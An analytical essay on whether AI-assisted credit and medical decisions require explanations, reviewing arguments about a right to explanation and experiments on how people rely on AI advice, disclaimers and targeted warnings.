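In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) sets out the opposing view before answering it. Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments that work for reasons nobody understands. In his view, a hospital that prefers an explainable program to a more accurate one will miss more disease, and patients will suffer for it. Durán and Jongsma argued in 2021 that doctors may trust a program's result if a reliable process produced it. A program that claimed to detect criminals from their faces would fail their standard however well it scored on tests, because experts have no reason to think that faces indicate crime. Maya Krishnan added in 2020 that people can find bias in a model without explaining it, by looking at who gets which results. The example of the two applicants supports her.

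Other critics doubt that human institutions meet the standard either. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar choices in other areas of policy. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider such cases "too rare and scattered" to support a right. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can provide the explanations that the moral arguments call for, and considers judging the systems by their outcomes instead.

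The charge of a double standard doesn't apply to Vredenburgh, who extends the right to bureaucracies as well as algorithms. American credit law does the same. The point about rarity is harder to answer. Letting people see their files would catch wrong data, and tests on many cases would catch both the newcomers' problem and most direct discrimination, which leaves few errors that only an explanation would reveal. But people may have a right to an explanation even if such errors are rare. Every defendant is entitled to a lawyer, though few are innocent people whom only a lawyer can save.

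Buijsman's own reply, like the critics' argument, is about results. A bank's results depend on both the program that produces the score and the loan officer who decides whether to follow it. If she has only a score, she can't easily judge when to follow it. She may rely on her own judgement when it is worse, or stop paying attention. In one experiment that Buijsman cites, professional recruiters assessed candidates less well with the more accurate of two programs, apparently because they made less effort. Opaque systems also make mistakes harder to correct afterwards. Someone who accepts all the facts in their file may still want to dispute the reasoning, but they can't do so without knowing what it was.

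Much of this is persuasive as a case against judging a program by its test score alone, but it is a weaker case for explanations, because Buijsman admits that feature contributions and counterfactuals have mostly failed to improve people's decisions in experiments. Buijsman suggests that these methods fail because they don't give people real understanding, and that better explanations would. That may be so, and a few experiments with explanations tailored to the task support it, but it largely depends on methods that don't yet exist. Buijsman also grants that if an opaque system still produces better decisions, the argument from results no longer counts against it.

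The practical suggestion, which doesn't depend on the bet, is to use opaque programs for tasks where nobody has to explain their output. One health insurer lets a program pay the claims that score well and sends the rest to employees, who decide without seeing AI advice. Everyone whose claim fails can then get reasons from the person who rejected it. If the invented bank did this, the program would approve the 9,500 applicants in the trial who scored 400 or more, and officers would judge the other 3,500 from scratch. This would take a lot of staff time. The officers' reasons might be rationalisations, but an applicant could challenge those reasons.

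### Justification in place of technical explanation

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, thinks that both sides look for the explanation in the wrong place. Philosophers of science distinguish the *context of discovery*, which is how someone came to a conclusion, from the *context of justification*, which is the grounds that support it. A chemist who gets an idea from a dream still has to defend it with experiments. Similarly, people expect a judge to give facts, legal provisions and an argument that connects them, not to describe which neurons fired or how her mind wandered during the hearing. In Górski's view, SHAP values, like the neurons, belong to the context of discovery. They help developers improve a model, but a bank that sends them to customers complies with the law only as a "regulatory fiction".

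Górski applies this to Article 18(8) of the consumer credit directive. A bank should set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and explain how its decision follows from them, so that the applicant and a supervisor can check the reasoning. A bank that buys a score shouldn't be able to say simply that the score decided the application, just as a judge can't simply say that an expert witness decided the case.

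An explanation in the form of an argument is much easier to contest, because the applicant can dispute its premises. Suppose the bank writes that people who use 70 percent of their credit limit are often close to missing payments, and that her income leaves too little room for another loan. She can reply that the balance was a single hospital bill and that she has nearly paid it off. She could not respond this way if the bank told her only that credit use contributed −60 points.

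A bank can write a good argument for a decision that it made on other grounds. If an applicant's religion changed a language model's decision, a careful letter about debt ratios could justify the outcome well and still be false about how it was reached. Judges can also rationalise, but a court of appeal can decide the case again on its merits, and few lenders offer anything as thorough. Górski rejects explanations that are *only* technical and reads the right as also covering a legal justification. This version of the view is safer because the applicant gets an argument that she can dispute, and a regulator can still check whether it matches what the model did.

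### Would a tested system with a good warning be enough?

Suppose the software firm has tested its program thoroughly, but nobody explains individual decisions. Every loan officer knows that the program's refusals are often wrong for people with short credit histories, and rechecks those files.

The warning should satisfy those who think accuracy is enough. Durán and Jongsma might even insist on it, since a program can hardly count as reliable for a group of people when 46 percent of its refusals in that group are wrong. Buijsman would be half satisfied, because information about performance lets people object to a system but not to what it decided about them. If the officers judged the short-history files without looking at the score, they could at least give those applicants reasons. The 2,200 refused applicants with longer histories would still get no reasons, including the 600 who would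 have repaid.

In Górski's view, the bank would still have to give each of them an argument. The warning would also raise the standard for that argument, because a bank that knows its scores are unreliable for a group can't honestly base a refusal on the score.

Vredenburgh would object that the applicant can't plan around a rule she doesn't know or challenge its use. A warning given only to the officers doesn't help her do either. A warning given to her might help more than Vredenburgh's argument about evidence suggests. Kyle Behm's "red" result was useless to anyone who couldn't interpret it, but "our scores are often wrong for people with histories as short as yours, so ask for a review and bring your rent receipts" needs no interpretation. A 46 percent chance of error is also clearly serious enough to trigger a review by Huang and Grote's standard, which most counterfactuals would not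 do, though she would still need the receipts to win the review.

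## What people do with explanations and warnings

A warning about short credit histories is useful only if it leads loan officers to overrule more of the wrong scores without overruling the right ones. The same is true of explanations that a bank shows its staff. Most experiments on this have used test cases, not live decisions, and their participants were usually doctors, medical students or *crowdworkers* (people paid to do short online tasks).

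### Measuring reliance instead of trust

Most studies ask people how satisfied they are with a system or how confident they feel. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice that is sometimes wrong, warns against relying on such answers. In one experiment it cites, people found searching with a language model more satisfying than ordinary search even when their decisions were less accurate.

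Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, use a stricter method. Each person answers a question alone, sees the system's advice, and answers again. The researchers count only cases where the first answer differed from the advice, because otherwise they can't tell whether the person relied on it. They then calculate two rates and a ratio:

- accepting correct advice = times people switched to correct advice ÷ times they could have
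- rejecting wrong advice = times people refused wrong advice ÷ times they could have
- ratio = share of correct advice accepted ÷ share of wrong advice accepted

A ratio of 1 means that people follow the advice equally often whether it is right or wrong. *Appropriate reliance* means scoring high on both rates.

Suppose two groups of loan officers judge files alone, and each group disagrees with the bank's program on 100 of them. The program is right on 60 of these and the officers on 40. One group then sees only the program's decision, and the other also sees an explanation.

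| | Decision only | Decision and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the program, out of 5 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Accepted the program's decision when it was right | 42 of 60 (70%) | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| Rejected it when it was wrong | 28 of 40 (70%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Ratio | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 70 | 63 |

If the bank looked only at trust, it would conclude that the explanations worked. Counting right decisions can mislead too, because the total depends on how often the program is wrong. If the program had been right in 90 of the 100 disagreements, the same two rates would have given the second group about 80 right decisions and the first group 70. The second group would still have accepted seven of the program's ten wrong decisions.

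*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found a similar pattern among people looking up information with a chatbot. Those who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's answer was correct and less accurate when it was wrong.

### Clinicians and a biased program

A trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023 tested whether explanations protect users from a bad system. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, three with an ordinary program's predictions, and three with predictions the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

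| Program | Change from the 73.0 percent accuracy without AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Ordinary, with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased, with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased program, a difference that was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the explanations may have helped a fair amount but clearly didn't solve the problem. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the trial's first author, Sarah Jabbour, said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. For example, a doctor who sees which part of an X-ray influenced a program still has to know whether that part should matter.

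Earlier work found even stronger over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

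The closest evidence on loan officers comes from the European Commission's research centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI program or one designed to be fair. The professionals followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whichever program it came from. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair program reduced gender bias in the decisions, but people's own biases still influenced their choices. The professionals made these decisions for an experiment, not in their actual work.

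### The average effect of explanations

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles about classification tasks, in which people choose among set answers. People helped by AI with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people helped by the same kind of AI without explanations. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, those gains would be about 5 points and less than 1 point.

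Even the smaller figure may be too high. Explanations added 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but 0.05 in studies with a low risk, which was not statistically significant. Feature contributions added 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07, and counterfactuals −0.02, but the differences between these types could be due to chance.

The average effect was small, but results varied a good deal between studies, so explanations may still matter in some cases. Haag also measured only accuracy, which can stay the same when explanations lead people to accept both more correct outputs and more wrong ones.

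Some medical studies show that an explanation may add little to an AI prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 percent with both a prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The same review includes a survey of 97 clinicians who rated another kind of image explanation highly for trust and clarity, but those ratings are not evidence that the explanation would improve a diagnosis.

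Explanations may do beginners more harm than good. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students in which misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over having no explanation.

A *Nature Medicine* study from August 2026 also looked at fluent explanations written by language models, in this case to help people identify skin conditions (MIT, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), these explanations raised people's confidence even when the model was wrong, and people often found vague or generic reasons more convincing. Clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction.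 People also relied more on the AI if they saw an explanation before forming their own view, which suggests asking users for their judgement first.

### When explanations helped

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a trial with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist reviewed 20 real past cases with scans. Some worked alone. Others had help from GPT-4, which gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

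Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors find and correct the model's errors.

Their figures on wrong diagnoses don't support that conclusion very well. Radiologists accepted 30.4 percent of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw its reasoning and between 25 and 31 percent when they saw only a diagnosis, so they rejected errors about equally often. Part of the benefit may have come from GPT-4's greater accuracy when it wrote out its reasoning, which was 80 percent, compared with 75 percent when it didn't. The radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better after the researchers adjusted for this difference. But when the researchers looked only at cases where the model was equally right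 or wrong in every group, the reasoning made no significant difference. That comparison doesn't settle the question, because it leaves out some of the cases where the advice mattered most.

When radiologists saw a ranked list of five options from a model, they accepted its first choice in 63 to 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong. Such a list resembles how doctors are trained to think, and having five options might be expected to make them more careful.

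How hard an answer is to check may explain some of the mixed results. Blanchard and colleagues find that people rely less on a chatbot's wrong answers when it cites its sources or visibly contradicts itself. Explanations alone can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, because an explanation can make an answer feel complete without giving the reader a source to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify. Bo and colleagues add that people tend to ignore an explanation that is more complicated than the task itself.

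If the program linked the 70 percent figure to the account it came from, a loan officer could see within a minute whether the account belonged to the applicant. But she can't check whether the applicant will repay, the way a radiologist can look at a scan again. So explanations probably help loan officers catch wrong data more than wrong predictions, though these experiments didn't compare the two.

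### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

The simplest warning is a general disclaimer. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then read advice in favour of the other diagnosis, presented as ChatGPT's. Half also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

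Students changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time with the notice and 15.3 percent without it. The estimate is so imprecise that the notice could have halved or doubled the odds of switching. The cases were also ambiguous by design, so the trial can't show whether students became better at telling good advice from bad.

Bo and colleagues showed this among 400 American crowdworkers, who answered difficult reasoning questions from a law school entrance test with advice from GPT-4o that was right half the time. One group saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". Another saw red or pink highlights on words where the model's uncertainty was high. A further group got an argument that implied the answer without stating it.

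| Form of the advice | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Answer implied, not stated | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the ratio. The other two made people reject more wrong advice, but they also seem to have made people reject more correct advice, although the second effect could be chance. When the task was to estimate the number of beans in a jar, no version significantly improved the ratio, and highlighting made people less willing to adopt good advice in full. The study made a dozen such comparisons, so a single significant improvement could easily be luck.

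The two studies' results may also differ because the crowdworkers were less sceptical to begin with. Without a warning, they accepted more than half of the wrong advice, while the medical students rarely accepted any, so a warning could do little to make the students accept less.

People are poor judges of whether a disclaimer affected them. In a small survey for *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 participants to rate a disclaimer's influence from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.40 when the disclaimer appeared in bold and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Position and format made no significant difference. Some participants took a disclaimer about AI as a sign of honesty, and one reported trusting the AI more because of it.

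### Naming the weakness

A warning that specifies when an AI is likely to fail should work better than a general one, because it shows people which outputs to check. Cabrera and colleagues tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) with 225 American crowdworkers, who spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. They were told that the AI was 90 percent accurate, but ten of each person's 30 items were of kinds it usually got wrong. One group saw a warning beside each of those ten, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

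The warning helped most clearly with two kinds of woodpecker. People could tell them apart without help, but did significantly worse when they saw the AI's answers, which were often wrong. When they also saw the warning, they did well again. A bank would hope for the same effect from a warning about short credit histories.

The warnings didn't significantly improve people's judgements of the fake reviews they were attached to. People are bad at spotting fake reviews anyway, and were right only 56 percent of the time without AI. A warning can make someone doubt an answer without helping them find a better one. For the loan officer, being told to ask for rent receipts may therefore matter as much as being told that the scores are often wrong.

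Across all 30 items, people who saw warnings did significantly better than people without AI in two of the three tasks. They didn't do significantly better than people who had the AI without warnings, but groups of 25 could have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Blanchard and colleagues call such targeted information promising but note the evidence is limited.

The warnings don't seem to have made people less willing to accept the AI's correct answers. On the other 20 items, where the AI was 95 percent accurate, people who saw warnings did about as well as those who didn't. Their ratings of the AI's helpfulness and their trust in it didn't change significantly either, so the effect on the woodpeckers wouldn't have shown up in a survey of opinions.

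Each warning appeared beside the item it concerned, so nobody had to remember it. By contrast, a loan officer who read a warning about short credit histories in a handbook months earlier has to remember it and notice that it applies to the current file.

### A traffic light for each case

A program can mark doubtful cases so that users don't have to find them themselves. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, asked 72 physicians to work through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers put serious errors into the advice for three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each piece of advice. The rating was the average from three other kinds of language model.

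Physicians who saw the traffic light and benchmark figure scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. This is one of the better results for any warning, although the cases were invented. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The overall score also combines cases with good and bad advice, so it doesn't show whether the signals made doctors reject some correct recommendations.

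The signal's reliability depends on the other language models that produce it, and they may be better at catching deliberately planted errors than mistakes they tend to make themselves. If all three made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

Hedged wording, such as "I'm fairly sure", is another way to signal confidence. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which researchers adjusted a language model's explanations to match its internal confidence. This narrowed the gap between how confident people were in the answers and how often the answers were right. If a model hedged every answer equally, the hedges would work like a disclaimer and wouldn't help people tell which answers were less reliable.

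### Training doctors to be sceptical

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, which assumes that awareness helps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70 percent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

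Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations and scored 84.9 percent on average. The other half got serious errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors hurt performance only in the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points.

The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so we can't tell how much the training helped, if at all. But the physicians still relied on AI far too much after 20 hours of training, which is much more than most banks would give a loan officer.

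### Repeated warnings and disappearing disclaimers

The usual worry about warnings is that people stop noticing them, which hospital staff call alarm fatigue. This could easily happen with the sepsis program whose alerts were right only 13 to 26 percent of the time. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to work best for new or occasional users and suggest showing it only where errors are particularly common.

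The experiments on warnings were too short to show whether a loan officer would still remember the same notice and act on it after a thousand applications. Bo and colleagues' participants typically finished in under ten minutes, and Cabrera and colleagues' in about fifteen. Blanchard and colleagues find that researchers usually record whether people followed the advice, but seldom whether they became suspicious of it or tried to check it. When a warning fails, it is therefore often unclear whether people missed it or noticed it and carried on.

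Chatbots have largely stopped including medical disclaimers in their answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) counted how often models included them.

| | Earlier share | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical questions | 26.3% (2022) | 0.97% |
| Interpretations of medical images | 19.6% (2023) | 1.05% |

EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study that tested models from OpenAI, Google and about a dozen other developers on 500 health questions and 1,500 images. The researchers counted an answer as including a warning only if it stated that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice. Telling someone to see a doctor didn't count, so the figures exaggerate how completely caution has disappeared.

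The researchers want to make disclaimers compulsory in all medical answers. The experiments give only weak support for this, since a sentence that appears under every answer doesn't help anyone identify the wrong ones. The researchers also suggest that a disclaimer should reflect how serious the case is and what the person asked. This is more promising because the disclaimer would vary with the risk.

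### What refused applicants do

Explanations need different measures for affected people, who don't choose whether to accept the system's output. The measures should be whether these people understand the refusal, correct mistakes in their file, challenge a wrong decision or improve their chances next time. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* describes American refusal notices as meant partly to show people where an application fell short, so that they can improve it or correct errors. The notices are also meant to discourage discrimination.

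Relatively little research seems to have tested whether explanations and warnings work. VanNostrand and colleagues found that people understood mock loan refusals better when the explanations gave ranges of values rather than single values, but the participants were not applying for real loans.

*Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) used invented customers, such as Julie, who applied for a loan of 18,000 dollars and was turned down because of her debt-to-income ratio. It offered a choice of explanations, some of which included an action that would change the relevant figure. These choices can show which explanation people prefer, but not which one would help an applicant get a loan.

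For a letter to lead to a correction, the applicant has to read it, recognise the mistake, know they can challenge it and then complain. Suppose 100 refused applicants have a wrong figure in their files. If 70 read the letter closely and half of those recognise the mistake, 35 people will know about it. In the Dutch survey on automated decisions, nearly two in five people didn't know they could demand human intervention. At that rate, about 21 of the 35 would know they could. If two-thirds of those 21 complained, that would be 14 of the 100. A clearer letter could help more people recognise the mistake and still achieve little if they didn't know their rights or thought a complaint was hopeless.

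A lender could test whether a more detailed notice helps people challenge wrong refusals. It could send half of its refused applicants the usual notice and the other half one that listed the figures it used and explained how to get a review, then count corrections, reviews and changed decisions. The number of reviews alone would be misleading, just like the number of times officers follow the program. A better notice would lead more wrongly refused applicants to challenge the decision, without an equal rise in challenges from everyone else.

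In the invented bank's trial, the program would refuse 1,300 people with short histories, 600 of whom would have repaid. If a new letter led 30 percent of good and bad borrowers alike to ask for a review, officers would get 390 files, and 46 percent would be wrong refusals, the same share as in a random selection. If the letter also asked for rent receipts, perhaps 40 percent of the good borrowers would respond and 20 percent of the others, because people who pay reliably are more likely to have good receipts. Officers would then get 380 files, and 63 percent would be wrong refusals. These response rates are guesses, but a lender could measure the real ones by sending out both letters.
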